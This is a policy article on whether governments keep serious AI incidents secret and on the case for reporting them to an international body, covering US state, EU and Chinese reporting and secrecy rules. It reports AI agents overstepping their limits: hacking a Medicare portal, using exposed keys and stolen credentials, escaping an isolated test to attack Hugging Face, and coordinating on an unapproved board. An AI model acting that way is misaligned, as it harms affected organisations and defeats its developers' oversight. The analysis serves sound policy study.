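# Government secrecy about dangerous AI incidents, and the case for reporting them to an international body

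## What a serious AI warning is, and who learns of it first

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence test their systems before release, and sometimes they find that a system has broken into somebody's computers, or that it could do something comparably dangerous. Such a finding is a serious AI warning if it is grave enough to matter to other countries. When the government of the country whose company runs the system (the home government) learns of one, it must decide whether to tell other governments, an international organisation or the public, or to keep the matter secret. States have argued over the same choice for decades after nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but they have much less practice with AI. One of the few publicly documented cases is a break-in at an Australian health-statistics website in June 2026.

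### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model was working as an agent, software that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI wanted the agent to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them.

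The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It ran commands on the portal's server without an account or password, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

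Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for weeks. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had logged the break-in by 12 August. About four weeks later, at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

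Staff found the email about a day and a half later, in a routine sweep of the inbox. After the weekend, on 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that monitors and tests AI models. A ministerial aide had suggested contacting the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

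Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident on 24 September, saying that the agent had opened "both public and non-public files" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Reuters called the incident the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website (*OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, The Business Times).

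On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

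The four weeks of fact-finding don't seem to have made OpenAI's reporting much more accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but in its statement at the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The Australian government's early account needed correcting too. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, described the agents' visits to three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later reported that on those visits its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and had accessed configuration data and job logs from the crime-statistics bureau of New South Wales. The company says it is unclear how much of the Victorian material was meant to be accessible.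 First reports of an AI incident will probably contain mistakes whether they come early or late, which is a reason to send them early and correct them.

### The chain of disclosure

Albanese's press conference came about fourteen weeks after the break-in. For up to eight of those weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its model had done. It then knew for at least four weeks without telling Australia. The Australian government had the email for the last two weeks, while the public still did not know about the incident.

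Part of that final fortnight was spent checking the flaw, and part was lost while an email sat in the wrong inbox, but some officials were also thinking about publicity. On 18 September the chief information security officer of Services Australia texted the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". A submission prepared for the minister that day used the word "classified" about the incident, though it is unclear whether the officials meant a legal secrecy marking or were only rating its severity.

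The biggest unknown is whether anyone in the US government, OpenAI's home government, knew about the Medicare break-in before Australia did. The nearest evidence comes from late September, when OpenAI said it had notified several US agencies "in recent weeks" that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on their websites, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Those agencies had therefore heard about activity on their own sites, but this doesn't show whether any of them had heard about the Australian incident.

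*OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, by Metz, Stone and Bleiberg for Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments, by 25 September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not know about the dozens of other cases when he announced Australia's, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). OpenAI seems to have told each organisation only about its own case, so only the company could see the pattern.

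The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Marles travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology leaders. OpenAI's security team had logged the breach some weeks earlier. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it by then or mentioned it.

A serious AI warning can pass through five sets of hands:

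1. the company that runs the system;
2. the home government;
3. the affected state, meaning a country whose people or computer systems the AI system has harmed or put at risk;
4. a receiving body, meaning an international organisation that states entrust with taking in, checking and passing on such warnings;
5. the public.

Real warnings can skip steps, as when OpenAI wrote directly to an agency of the affected state. The published timeline includes no receiving body. Each step can also contain several smaller ones, and the warning took nine days to get from a Services Australia inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

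The company usually learns of an incident first because most of the evidence is in its own logs. By early October OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, and using around 7,000 dedicated processors, to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents of this kind. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Services Australia could search its own server logs once it knew what to look for, but it could not run that larger search.

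A company was responsible for most of the avoidable delay in the Medicare case, which made the delay comparatively easy to expose. When a senator asked for the correspondence, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it. An executive also flew in from the United States to give a committee the explanation it had requested.

The problem is harder when a government holds the information. Suppose OpenAI had told the US government on 12 August, and an official had classified the report, marking it secret under a law that punishes anyone who passes it on. (Nothing public suggests that this happened.) American officials could then have faced prosecution for telling Australia. Services Australia might have kept the flawed portal online indefinitely, and the Australian parliament cannot force another country's government to hand over its files.

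### Incidents, capability warnings and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorised limits in a way that could have caused harm. The Medicare break-in is the second kind. OpenAI had not authorised the access, and an agent that can run commands and write files on a government server could damage it. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and on the evidence so far he seems to be right.

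A failed break-in is still an AI incident if the attempt could have done harm. Researchers at Transluce, an AI security firm, said that another OpenAI agent tried and failed to hack the US Education Department's website to collect information from its civil rights office. OpenAI said it was still investigating that episode, and that none of its agents' dealings with US government sites amounted to a breach. Other episodes are harder to classify. OpenAI's agents also posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website on an online forum, which was odd, but it is difficult to name anyone this put at risk.

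A capability warning is a test result showing that a system can do something dangerous, although nothing has yet gone wrong. For example, a developer might give a model a sealed-off copy of the software that hospitals use, and the model might work out how to take control of it in an afternoon. Every hospital using that software would then be at risk, even if none had been attacked. In a similar real case from the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing found that it did not meet the company's safety standards, The Business Times reported. This may not have been a capability warning, because a model can also fail a safety standard through what it tends to do.

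Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct what an AI system does. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff were not watching, which is a failing but not a loss of control. The company says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and triggered a human review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that the system's developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, that all three came together in that attack. The same story describes loss of control itself as something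 people fear may happen one day. A full example still has to be hypothetical, such as an agent that has copied itself onto machines its developer cannot find and keeps working after the developer has switched off the original.

Of these, capability warnings are the hardest to get anyone to pass on. An incident usually leaves traces on another party's computers. Services Australia's staff checked OpenAI's account against the agency's own logs, and Transluce was able to report an attempt on the Education Department's website even though it does not work for the department. A test inside a company's own research environment leaves no such traces, so if the company and its home government both stay quiet about the result, outsiders have no logs to check and there is no victim to complain. Kwon's concession at the hearing suggests that outsiders catch little even when there are traces. The agent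 had written files onto a government server, and the server's owner found out only through an email.

A capability warning also has no obvious recipient. OpenAI knew whom to write to about the Medicare portal because the portal had an owner. But if a model can take over hospital software, every country that runs the software has an interest in knowing, and no single country is the affected state. A home government may feel no duty to warn all of them, even if it would feel bound to warn a single victim.

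Officials who hold a test result can also easily put off acting on it. They can always ask for another test, and since nothing has gone wrong yet, no event forces them to decide. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra gave the public a hint that testing had gone badly. But the model that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one, and when a company finds a dangerous ability in an internal model, it has no release to cancel, so the public gets no such hint.

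### Three kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean at least three different acts, though people who argue about secrecy often speak of it as one. A good reason to refuse one of these acts may not justify refusing the others.

A government can tell the public, as Albanese did on 24 September. This is the most open of the three options, but it informs attackers as well as defenders. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare flaw on 10 September instead of emailing them, anyone with the skill to use them could have entered the portal, which stayed online for another five days. That is a sound argument for waiting to tell the public until the portal was down, but not for waiting to tell Services Australia, the only party that could take it down.

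A government can confidentially tell another government about an AI incident. The AI-incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is meant for such messages. When a message of this kind formally reports that a defined event has happened, it is called a notification. OpenAI's email was private and reached an affected state, but because it came from a company, it did not commit the US government to anything or show the Australian government what US officials knew. The sender of a confidential message can also choose who receives it, and may warn an ally but not a rival that uses the same flawed software.

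A government can also tell an international body in confidence and let that body decide which other states need to know. This is different from a public statement, even one made at an international organisation. When Albanese told the UN General Assembly on 24 September that the breach was unacceptable, his speech did not give any UN office the job of checking the facts and warning other countries with similar portals.

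A body that took on that job could reach states that the home government would never think to call or would prefer not to. It would also need technical staff. Services Australia confirmed OpenAI's account of the flaw five days after the email arrived, with help from penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. A country without such specialists would have to trust the company or the home government, unless the receiving body could check the account itself.

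## How warnings reach governments, and where they stop

A government can warn other countries only about AI incidents it knows of, and it usually learns of them from the company involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different kinds of task). Three US states have since passed reporting laws. The United States, where OpenAI and most of its main rivals are based, still has no general federal reporting law.

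### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

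All three make developers of the largest models report any "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs), or tampering with them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
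2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that amounts to a crime such as murder or theft. Risks from lawful activity of the federal government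 don't count.

The states differ more in how they handle companies' reports. The table draws on SB 53's reporting section as published by Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed version, which predates the final act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
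|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
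| Open to public-records requests? | No | No | No |
| Who else may receive the report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, state agencies |

A report can contain very little detail. The company gives the date, its reasons for thinking the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. In California and New York, the company also states whether it was using the model internally. It may amend the report later. A large developer that fails to report in New York or Illinois risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

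The duty to report incidents mostly misses capability warnings, because a worrying test result injures nobody. However, large developers must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months in New York and Illinois. This is the closest the three laws come to requiring developers to report capability warnings. New York's office may forward the summaries as well as incident reports, but California and Illinois make the summaries hard to pass on. In those two states, the clause that lets officials forward incident reports does not mention the summaries, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security.

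### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It announced this the next day. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

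The scale became public later, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the attack arguably fell outside the definition in California's law, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. Only California's law was in force, but the definitions in all three laws match, so the answer would be the same under each.

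The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and there were none, so even if OpenAI lost control of its agents, the loss of control isn't reportable. The clause on catastrophic harm doesn't apply either, because the harm was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The remaining clause, on deception, applies only if several conditions all hold, including that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents got round restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, but they may just have been using every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later account of the message board strengthens the case that the agents subverted a control, but it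 doesn't settle whether they deceived anyone.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One argument that the incident does satisfy it is that the statutes expressly list a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a route to catastrophe, and this was such an attack. But a lawyer advising OpenAI could reasonably have said that the company had nothing to report.

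The definition therefore makes the duty to report depend on facts that usually emerge only from an investigation. If California's 15 days ran from 20 July, they ended on 4 August, three weeks before METR published. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce such information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it before reporting. They would make companies report whatever is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They argue that the law can cover a wide range of incidents when each report is only a few lines long, and that legislators can keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

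Their proposal on timing is less convincing from another country's point of view. They think many events like the Hugging Face attack could have relaxed deadlines, with a simple notice first where rapid reporting would interfere with containing the damage. That suits a government that wants to learn from incidents, but an affected state may still be running the vulnerable system, as Australia was in the Medicare case. Every incident should therefore probably require that first notice.

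### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a separate duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. Article 55(1)(c) requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets out the procedure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the code's ninth commitment the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

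Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas a death in an American state triggers a report only if it results from one of a few listed causes. Signatories of the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the affected parties, the model's role and the root cause, so the AI Office should learn far more than California's Office of Emergency Services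 would.

A second European duty, under Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on a system's use. The article applies from 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have deferred the requirements for high-risk systems themselves to December 2027 and August 2028. The whole Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so neither duty covers them.

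### The gap in Washington

No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion piece about the planned US–China incident channel. Two bills that would have changed this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

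On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Lee and Hedlin write that it contains a commitment to identify and fix safety problems, but no requirement or deadline for reporting them to a regulator. A company could therefore fix a problem without reporting it and still comply with the accord.

The administration's "Super Intelligence Force" may eventually fill part of the gap. It is developing ways for companies to report breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents to the government. It is not a regulator, so somebody else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). If the Force receives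 reports itself, they will go to an organisation whose head also oversees the US intelligence agencies, where secrecy is routine.

Until then, the federal government depends on companies to warn it voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute reviewed company policies up to late 2025 for promises to notify governments. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second security level provided, though it has since rewritten that policy. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum,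 so a competitor might hear of a dangerous capability before any government did.

A federal reporting rule could also change what the states receive. All three state laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's. New York would still require copies of the reports, but California's law has no such requirement, so its reports might go only to the federal government.

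### China

China's reporting rules are older than the American ones, but they grew out of the control of online content. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023), a provider that finds unlawful AI-generated content must promptly remove or disable it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. It must also report misuse by its users. Separate provisions on "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes, require providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and make a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments. The Future of Life Institute, which summarises both sets of rules, notes that Article 14 isn't directly tied to catastrophic events.

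So a Chinese company has a clear duty to report it if its chatbot writes a banned political text, but neither rule clearly applies if its agent breaks into a foreign server. This gap may matter less than it would in the United States, because the Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies and can question them without a reporting statute. The Cyberspace Administration has also recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. Together with the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), it has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

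Lee and Hedlin describe a problem of coordination and skill. Those two agencies share oversight with the industry ministry, the science ministry and others, and no central body specialises in AI safety. Some agencies lack technical staff. Many people with those skills work in private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its logs. A foreign government that received a warning from Beijing might not know which agency had checked it.

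### Designs for a national reporting regime

A proposal by Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would close some of these gaps. Ortega groups advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and certain hazardous life sciences research as "security-critical" sectors, where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people in a short time. His proposal borrows from the American rules for the other three. In aviation, for instance, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes rules in response.

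Under his regime, a company would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a model to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. It might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit flaws in realistic software. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident. If a researcher showed a month after release that the model could give this help, the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if no attack had occurred.

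The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents, and require all relevant AI companies to fix the weakness. This would improve greatly on the state laws because it would cover near misses and at least some capability warnings without requiring proof of deception.

Ortega's regime has a serious limit, though, because it covers only publicly released systems, and the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in both involved unreleased models. He acknowledges that companies could write such cases for internal use too, and the events of 2026 suggest that they should. A company that writes its own claims also has an incentive to make them so vague that hardly any event would weaken them. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in any duty that depends on a company's own risk assessment, because the company gains by doing the assessment badly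 or not at all unless the law sets minimum requirements for it.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven choices that the designer of any such system has to make:

- the goal, which can be learning from incidents or holding someone accountable for them;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether reports concern safety, rights or security;
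- how far a danger must have developed, from a mere hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether reporters are named openly, known only in confidence or anonymous;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

Reporting systems that pursue both learning and accountability are reportedly rare, because people are reluctant to report their mistakes to a body that can fine them. Aviation addresses this with separate channels, and the Federal Aviation Administration alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The American state laws combine mandatory reports with fines and mostly require a report only after actual harm, so they appear to be designed for accountability. For warning other countries, the most important choices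 are how early a report is due and whom the recipient may tell.

### Whether a report can cross a border

None of these laws obliges a government to pass a company's report to another government. The California and Illinois laws name only American recipients. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" is broader, and nothing in the reporting section limits it to the United States, so on a literal reading the office could send a report to a Canadian agency. It would probably hesitate, because a foreign government need not follow the New York rule that keeps forwarded reports confidential, and because American states generally leave foreign relations to the federal government.

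Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. They expect the AI Office to soon hold information useful to American public safety, and they urge the United States and its close allies to share selected information about AI security incidents.

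A company's report can cross a border more easily than a government's. The EU's reporting duty applies to any American company that puts its models on the European market, so such a company may have to report a serious incident to the EU even though no federal law requires it to tell the US government. New York's act also covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based. The EU's duty less clearly covers an experimental model that a company has never offered in Europe.

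Other countries can count on seeing very little. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise US national security.

Suppose an agent run by a Californian company damages a hospital network in Australia and injures a patient, and the company accepts that it lost control. Under SB 53, the company has up to 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if more injuries are imminent. The state may inform the federal government but doesn't have to. If it does, the law doesn't require federal officials to tell Australia or prevent them from classifying what they have learned.

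## Why a government might classify an AI incident

American officials who learn of an AI incident can usually find a lawful reason to classify it, and China's secrecy law is even broader. Whether officials would keep an incident secret depends on what they expect to lose by disclosing it and how likely they think it is to become public anyway.

### What American officials may classify

The American rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises government secrecy, was still applying the order in August 2026, as ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) shows. Under the order's text, reproduced in ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), information can become classified only if four conditions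 all hold:

1. an official with classification authority makes the decision;
2. the US government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government;
3. the information falls into one of eight categories;
4. the official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Several of the categories fit an AI incident. One covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure that relate to national security. Others cover foreign relations, intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian government portal, a report of the incident could affect relations with Australia. If American agencies ran the same software as the portal, the report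 would also describe a weakness in their systems.

The second condition protects companies to some extent. When a company reports an incident, the government controls its copy of the report and can classify that copy. The company could probably still tell Australia what its own logs show, unless it had signed an agreement not to.

An AI company has much less freedom to share what it finds when it tests a model for the government or on government systems. In June 2026, an unnamed official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tried the company's Mythos model on highly secure government computers, and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). If a foreign ministry used some of the same software, Anthropic probably couldn't have warned it without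 permission.

The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the facts don't reveal separately. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, apparently informing each about its own case. Officials could therefore classify a federal list of all those cases even if every organisation on it had made its own case public.

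Warnings from foreign governments get extra protection, because the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. If Japan told the United States in confidence about a dangerous AI agent, the presumption would reassure Japan that its warning would stay confidential, but it would also make American officials slower to warn South Korea.

Officials can still share classified information, but they choose who receives it. They can release it to foreign partners, and an agency head may disclose it to people without a clearance if an imminent threat to life requires it.

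### The ban on hiding mistakes

Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not use classification to prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that needs no protection. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must not classify it.

This ban's weakness is that it depends on an official's purpose. If a federal laboratory tested a model carelessly and the model got onto a hospital network, the report would describe both the laboratory's mistake and the flaw the model used to get in. An official who mainly wanted to hide the mistake could cite the flaw as the reason to classify the report, and outsiders couldn't read the report to check. The rule on significant doubt wouldn't help them in court either, because under the order it creates no rights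 subject to judicial review.

Officials who already have lawful access can challenge a classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. The last appeal below the President goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In August 2026 more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the panel, and the Information Security Oversight Office attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines. A warning about an AI system may be useful for only a few days, so an appeal is unlikely to get it released in time. Classification normally lasts 10 years if officials can't set an earlier date for declassification, and they can extend it to 25.

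### Secrecy around American AI testing

The federal programme for testing advanced models gives some idea of how officials would handle a capability warning. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 with the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, under terms that include nondisclosure.

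The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it contains no procedure for sharing them with other governments. If the NSA found that a model could take over hospital software, the finding would come from a classified process, and someone would have to decide to release it before a foreign health ministry could learn of it.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system would help attackers, and a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them. But the administration has also kept quiet about the programme's general rules and participants. When the NSA's deputy director discussed the programme in August, he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

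Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) gives the group's side in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, claiming that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. By its own terms, the June order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, but outsiders can't easily tell who is right while the framework is secret.

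The government responded in mid-September with 132 pages, nearly all blanked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", withheld partly on national-security grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The letter also cited confidential business information and legal privilege, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether those grounds are valid.

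TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson defending the secrecy of unclassified material: "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". None of these records describes an AI incident. But if officials will keep a seven-page description of a voluntary programme from the public, they will probably be at least as careful with a test result that reveals a dangerous ability.

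Classifying an incident may not keep it secret. The Mythos test became public because Senator Mark Warner mentioned it at a hearing on 11 June. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. The official who spoke to the Associated Press later that month was more cautious and said that finding certain vulnerabilities within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, so foreign governments were left with two conflicting accounts.

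### Secrecy law in China and the European Union

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets about defence, diplomacy, science and technology, and economic and social development, among other subjects. An AI incident could fall under any of these. The law has three levels of secrecy, with normal maximum terms of 10, 20 and 30 years. The 2024 revision also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have adverse effects if leaked.

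China's secrecy law does not expressly ban classifying information to hide errors or embarrassment, as American rules do. China has sometimes kept secret what would be routine news elsewhere, and until 2005 it treated the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets. A Chinese company that wanted to warn a foreign hospital about a problem with its AI agent would have to consider whether the warning might reveal a state secret.

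In the European Union, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the AI Act excludes purely military and national-security systems. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If an agent built solely for the German army escaped onto a Polish power company's network, the AI Act would not require Germany to tell the AI Office or Poland.

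The exclusion covers only models that are exclusively military. If the army had bought a model that was also on sale to hospitals, the developer's ordinary reporting duties could still apply.

### How governments decide whether to reveal a software flaw

Governments already face a similar choice when they discover a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. They can tell the maker, who can repair it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into an opponent's computers. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from around 2010. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017.

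An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which normally informs the other participating agencies within one working day. Each agency then has five working days to say whether it has a stake in the decision and whether it agrees with the recommendation to disclose or withhold. If they disagree, their specialists try to settle the matter before it goes to the Equities Review Board, a panel of officials from across the government.

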